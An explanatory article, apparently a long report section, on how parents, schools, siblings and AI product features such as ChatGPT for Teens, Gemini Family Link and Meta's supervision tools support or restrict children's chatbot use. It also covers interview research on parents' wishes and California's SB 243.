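Trials show that training parents can change what happens at home, but the evidence is mostly about screen time, which has little bearing on AI use. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo et al., 2025) reviewed 11 studies of programmes that taught parents to keep children safe with digital technology. The pooled effect on children's screen time across five randomised trials was g = -0.47 (95% confidence interval -0.85 to -0.08), where a negative number means less screen time. If screen time follows a bell curve, the average child of a trained parent spent less time on screens than about 68% of the comparison children.

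That is a respectable effect, but the results varied widely between trials. The I² was 88%, which means that most of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Some programmes probably worked much better than average and others hardly at all. Zgambo and colleagues also pooled three non-randomised studies, but the confidence interval runs from -4.36 to 8.16, which is too wide to be useful.

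Another weakness is that only two of the six randomised trials in the review clearly kept parents from knowing which group they were in. A father who has just taken a course on screen time might report less of it because he knows what the researchers hope to hear.

Reducing screen time does not necessarily reduce harm. A typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, according to Common Sense Media (2026), and generative AI apps made up only 0.4% of smartphone use in Maheux and colleagues' data. A programme could cut an hour of videos without changing any of a child's conversations with chatbots. A family that started sharing AI sessions might even count as a failure, because those sessions are also screen time.

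Parents in these programmes learned more about digital safety, and more of them intended to act on it. This is encouraging, since many parents misunderstand how chatbots work. But knowledge helps a child only if it raises one of the quantities in the model. To test whether it does, a trial would have to measure whether trained parents spot more of a chatbot's mistakes or, better, whether their children handle AI more safely when alone.

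The Internet Matters page *What is AI and is it safe?* (Peckham) already links to a guide for parents on talking about AI with children of different ages. A guide takes parents little time, but the parents who look for one are probably those who need it least. The four-week Character.ai study came closer to a training programme, but nearly a third of its families dropped out because they didn't have time. A shorter version might keep more families, though it could also teach them less.

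### Teachers, siblings and friends

About a quarter to a third of weekday use falls in school hours, when teachers are the adults present. A teacher with 28 pupils can't sit beside each of them, but can teach the whole class a way to check an answer. In the model, this raises carry-over without taking any parent's time. If a few lessons raised t from 5% to 7%, the reduction in harm would grow by 1.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.1 points the parent in the example achieves by catching problems directly. The lessons would also reach children whose parents never join in.

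Schools have so far done more to explain their rules than to teach these skills. In Common Sense Media's survey, 73% of children had heard from a school or teacher what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork. Only 56% had heard how to use it safely, and 51% had heard how to tell whether its information is accurate. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of them use it in ways that leave the critical thinking to the AI.

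Some children get no guidance on AI safety from their parents or school. In the same survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 44% had never had a parent talk to them about it, and 44% had never had their school do so. If the two were unrelated, about 19% would have heard from neither. Librarians could help some of these children by running sessions for families in public libraries, but this is a guess.

Siblings are often with a child when parents aren't. The Australian children aged 10 and 11 spent 2.8 hours on a weekday with siblings and no parent, slightly more than they spent with their parents. By ages 14 and 15, this had fallen to 1.8 hours. An older sister may understand chatbots better than her parents do, and her younger brother may show her things he would hide from them.

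An older sister may not want to oversee her brother's AI use at all. She might find a rude chatbot funny, or introduce him to a companion app he would never have found. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include knowing what is going on and wanting to reduce the risk. A sibling often meets the first condition, but less reliably the second. It also seems unfair to make a 15-year-old responsible for what an AI tells her brother.

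In Common Sense Media's survey, 56% of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to an AI chatbot. For many teenagers, the first person to hear about a disturbing conversation with a chatbot will therefore be someone their own age. A parent can prepare by asking a daughter what she would do if a friend showed her such a chat. She may find this easier to answer than a question about her own chats.

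## How could AI products support shared use?

Few parents have much time to sit beside a child who is using AI, so it would help if AI products made shared sessions easier to start and more useful. As of late 2026, the main chatbots give parents many ways to limit or check a child's use but very little that helps parent and child use AI together.

### What the main products offer parents

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age in that range, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. It requires no action from a parent and has stricter safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and dangerous activities. It also isn't supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

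OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists 11 settings that become available when parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can turn off features such as voice, image generation and saved memories, or set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. They can also make new chats start in study mode, in which the chatbot asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Quiet hours and the study mode setting are both off by default.

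Linked parents can't read any of their teenager's conversations. They may get a notification if trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm, disordered eating or, in some cases, violence. OpenAI's head of youth and families told the technology site Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour (*How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*). Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a message if the teenager does so. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so if the parents live apart, only one of them will get the notifications.

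For children under 13, Google keeps Gemini off until a parent turns it on in Family Link, an app for managing children's accounts. Google emails the parent when the child first uses Gemini. In the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, children with these supervised accounts can't use Gemini. Google advises parents to explore Gemini with their child and to explain that it isn't a friend.

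Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a feature for parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. It shows them which topics the teenager has asked Meta's AI assistant about in the past seven days, but not the messages. According to Hutchinson's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026), Meta added alerts in July for chats about suicide or self-harm. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that Meta extended supervision in October to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter content setting.

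The topics are broad. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, and a question about any of these shows parents the whole group. A father who sees this topic can't tell whether his son asked about a sore knee or about drugs. In one of Meta's examples, a question about how to comfort a friend appears as "Relationships", a topic that also includes relationship struggles and self-identity.

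In October 2025, Meta also promised parents controls for blocking particular AI characters or all of them (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). In January 2026, before delivering these controls, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to characters worldwide while it built a new version.

Character.AI had already gone in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks. According to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, it offered teenagers Stories instead, in which they choose how a plot develops.

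Character.AI also has a weekly email report for parents, which it launched in March 2025, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reproduces Character.AI's description of it. The report covers how long the teenager spent on the site and which characters they used most. The teenager has to set up the reports by entering a parent's email address, but can't stop them without the parent's confirmation.

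| Product | Restriction | Supervision | Support for shared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ages 13 to 17 | Quiet hours; switches for individual features | Notifications about serious safety concerns | None among the parental settings |
| Gemini, under 13 | Off until a parent turns it on | Email at first use | Advice to explore it together |
| Meta AI, teenagers | Time limits; stricter content setting; no AI characters | Topics from the past seven days; alerts about suicide and self-harm | Suggested questions, including a request for a demonstration |
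| Character.AI, under 18 | No open-ended chat | Weekly report on time and top characters | None in the weekly report |

The last column contains only advice, and Meta's is the most practical. Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center to develop 11 suggested questions for parents to ask, including whether their teenager would show them how they use AI. Meta also suggests that parents look at the list of topics with their teenager instead of checking it alone, which would turn a supervision tool into a way to start a conversation.

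A parent and child who sit down together have to decide whose account to use, and either choice has a drawback. ChatGPT's teen protections apply to the teenager's account, so a girl using her mother's account would probably get the adult version. On her own account, the chatbot might mention something from its saved memories that she had told it in private. A shared mode with teen protections on and personal memories off would avoid both problems, but OpenAI's parental settings don't include one.

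### How many families turn the controls on

There is very little public data on how many families use these tools. Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but gave no starting figure. Enrollment could have risen from 2% to 5% of teenagers, or from 20% to 45%. The help pages for ChatGPT and Gemini include no figures on uptake.

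Enrolment also overstates use, since a parent can link an account and never look at it again. To show whether families use the tools, companies would need to publish how many teenagers have a linked parent, how many of those parents change a setting, and how many look at the information more than once.

### What parents asked for in interviews

The most detailed evidence on what parents want from such tools comes from *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* by Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026). The researchers showed 24 American parents simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. They used a small OpenAI model to generate 160 exchanges for children aged 6 to 18 and removed those that were too similar, leaving 66. Four other parents rated how realistic and how worrying each one was. The final 12 were mostly exchanges that seemed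 realistic but divided these four parents.

In separate exchanges, children asked how to reach a social platform that the school had blocked, how to get only perfect scores, how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, and how to insult someone at school, and one child wrote "I love you."

Many of the parents reacted more strongly to what the child had asked than to the chatbot's reply. Twenty of the 24 thought at least one question might show harmful intentions, and five saw signs that a child was becoming too dependent on the chatbot. Another five doubted that the chatbot's safeguards would hold if a child kept rephrasing a request.

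The most common complaint about the replies, from 13 parents, was that the chatbot had missed what lay behind the question. For example, it gave the child who wanted perfect scores encouragement and study tips, but a few parents thought it should have considered whether the question was a sign of an unhealthy mindset. Ten parents objected to the delivery, mostly because a reply didn't make the risks clear enough. Eight thought replies were unsuitable for the child's age, such as an answer about a forgotten stove that used the word "asphyxiation". Five worried that replies gave children new ideas, such as waiting until they got home to use the blocked platform.

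When asked how the chatbot should have replied, 14 parents wanted it to find out what the child meant, 14 wanted it to explain what was wrong with the request, and 10 wanted it to direct the child to a parent or other family member. A parent sitting with the child can ask why the child wants to know, and will often have a better idea of the answer than the chatbot does.

However, hardly any parents asked to be there. They could mention more than one way of being involved:

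| How parents wanted to be involved | Parents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Get an alert about worrying activity | 20 |
| Read the full transcript afterwards | 13 |
| Read a summary afterwards | 8 |
| Be with the child during use | 1 |
| Check in during use | 1 |

This isn't good evidence that parents don't want to use AI with their children. The interviewers asked whether parents would want to be aware of each exchange and how they would want to be informed, questions that invite answers about alerts and transcripts. Many of the exchanges were also ones a child would avoid having in front of a parent, such as a request for a picture of a naked person. The same parents might be happy to spend half an hour using a chatbot with their child to plan a holiday or revise for a history test.

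Alerts may also be less useful than these parents hoped, because serious problems are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 chats involve a real danger, and software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would send about 1,000 false alerts along with the nine real ones, and most parents would soon stop reading the alerts. This is probably one reason OpenAI has people review concerns about self-harm before it notifies a parent.

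Parents of younger children were more likely to want full transcripts, while parents of older children tended to prefer alerts. Driscoll and colleagues think children's chats should be private by default. They suggest that parents who want access should say what it is for and how long it will last, and that the chatbot could help the family negotiate this. The researchers did not ask any children what they thought of this.

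### Designs for using AI together

Researchers have tried some shared-use designs with families but have only proposed others. No study has shown that any of these designs reduces harm, so each would need a test that could show whether it fails.

The simplest way to support shared use is a joint first session. A chatbot could suggest that new teenage users start with a parent beside them before using it alone. Gupta and colleagues recommend this for AI companions, and the families in their Character.ai study did a long version of it. ChatGPT for Teens already introduces new users to its learning and safety features, and OpenAI could offer a version for parents and teenagers to do together, perhaps when they link their accounts.

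A pleasant first joint session could reassure the parent without making the teenager more careful. To test this, a company could invite a random half of newly linked families to a joint session and compare how often teenagers in the two groups run into serious problems when using the AI alone. It should also ask parents whether they have dropped any other rules.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of teenagers run into a serious problem in a year, and that a joint session reduces this to 9%. If every invited family took part, the trial would need about 13,500 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one in five took part, the invited group's rate would fall only to 9.8%, and the trial would need about 350,000 in each group. Comparing only the families who took part with those who didn't would be easier but misleading, because parents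 who accept the invitation are probably more involved to begin with. University researchers could hardly run a trial of this size, but a company with millions of teenage users could.

A parent and child could also use the same chatbot separately and then compare its responses. Gupta and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It would suit a parent who works in the evenings, because the two don't have to be online at the same time. A father and daughter could each tell the chatbot about a quarrel they had and see whether it sided with each of them.

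A parent and child may not be using the same product. An adult's ChatGPT account lacks the teen protections, so a parent could get a wrong impression of the replies their child receives. Companies could let parents try the teen version. To test whether comparing notes with their child teaches parents anything, researchers could ask them before and after to predict how the chatbot would reply to the child's questions.

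Gupta and colleagues also propose letting teenagers choose which exchanges to show a parent. Teenagers in their study made a similar choice during the solo weeks, when they told their mothers only what they felt comfortable sharing. A teenager can already share a screenshot, but a built-in tool could include the earlier messages that a parent needs to understand the exchange.

The best measure of a sharing tool would be the percentage of teenagers who tell an adult, among those who see something upsetting. The number of shared chats would be less useful because a teenager might show the funny ones and hide the upsetting ones. In Common Sense Media's survey, 33% told an adult, and a sharing tool that didn't raise that figure would have missed its main purpose.

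AI products could offer group chats in which the parent, the child and the chatbot all write. Some of the teenagers in the Character.ai study preferred using companions with other people, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that one-to-one chat dominates because of inherited design assumptions. But if the chatbot replied to every message, parent and child might talk to it instead of to each other. To avoid this, it could stay quiet until someone addressed it by name. Researchers could count how often family members responded to each other and check whether the child moved anything personal to a private chat.

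Chatbots could also prompt families to talk. Rosita's family questions got parents and young children talking about a story, and a homework chatbot could suggest that a student explain the answer to someone at home. Engadget points out that teenagers can ignore ChatGPT's homework reminders, and they could ignore these prompts just as easily. A record of who tapped "done" would show only that they had dismissed the message, so a better test would be to ask parent and child separately the next day whether they had talked.

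Prompts about serious subjects could seriously harm a child by sending them to the wrong person. A chatbot should not tell a boy to discuss a problem with his father if the boy is afraid of him. Some parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires* recognised that children may hesitate to approach a parent, and wanted the chatbot to suggest helplines or school counsellors as well.

Children could also build their own bot. Gupta and colleagues had teenagers do this, and it made characters seem less like people to several of the families. But a child might grow fonder of a bot they made, or trust it more. Researchers could test trust by planting the same mistakes in the child's bot and in a stranger's, and seeing which ones the child catches. They could test attachment by checking how much time the child spends with the bot a month later, since a single afternoon would not reveal it.

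### Who should be responsible for safety?

Critics argue that parental controls shift the burden of safety from companies to families. Engadget reports that parents must link accounts and switch many of ChatGPT for Teens' most important learning features on or off, and that child-safety experts think the default restrictions don't go far enough. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is among the ChatGPT features that most encourage attachment. Yet ChatGPT uses saved memories by default in many places, and a parent who has never thought about memory has no reason to look for the setting that turns it off.

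As a hypothetical example, suppose a fifth of parents link accounts and a quarter of those turn memory off. Only 5% of teenagers would then use ChatGPT without memory, and they would probably not be the ones at greatest risk. Any tool that depends on parents has this weakness. If memory were off by default, it would be off for every teenager whose parent hadn't turned it on.

Defenders reply that parents know their own child and are entitled to a say. A company may not know that a girl is recovering from an eating disorder, but her mother does and can turn off the ChatGPT feature that connects to health data. The parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires* often wanted different replies even when they shared a concern, so no default will suit every family. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called ChatGPT's parental controls "a good starting point" and said they work best alongside conversation,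 clear rules and active involvement, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*.

The critics seem right about protections that nearly every family would want. Hardly any parent wants a chatbot to encourage self-harm or take part in sexual role-play with a 13-year-old, so it makes little sense for a child's safety to depend on whether someone found the right setting. The defenders have a better case where sensible families differ, such as on how late a teenager may use a chatbot or whether it may help with an essay. Mosseri and Wang write that parents "already have a lot on their plates", which supports strong defaults as much as simple controls.

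Meta and Character.AI restricted access to AI characters for all teenagers rather than leaving the decision to parents. This protects children whose parents would never have opened the settings. But a mother and son can no longer explore these characters together on his account, although he may still come across similar ones elsewhere.

### What the law requires

Companies now have some legal duties regardless of what parents do. As enacted, California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. The law was signed in October 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It defines companion chatbots partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation, so it may also cover some general-purpose chatbots.

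If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI and, during long sessions, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue. The law as enacted does not require parental controls, alerts to parents or any support for shared use.

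Courts can also require companies to act. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

A law could hardly make parents use AI with their children, but it could require companies to publish how many families use their parental tools and how many alerts prove justified. Similarly, SB 243 requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.
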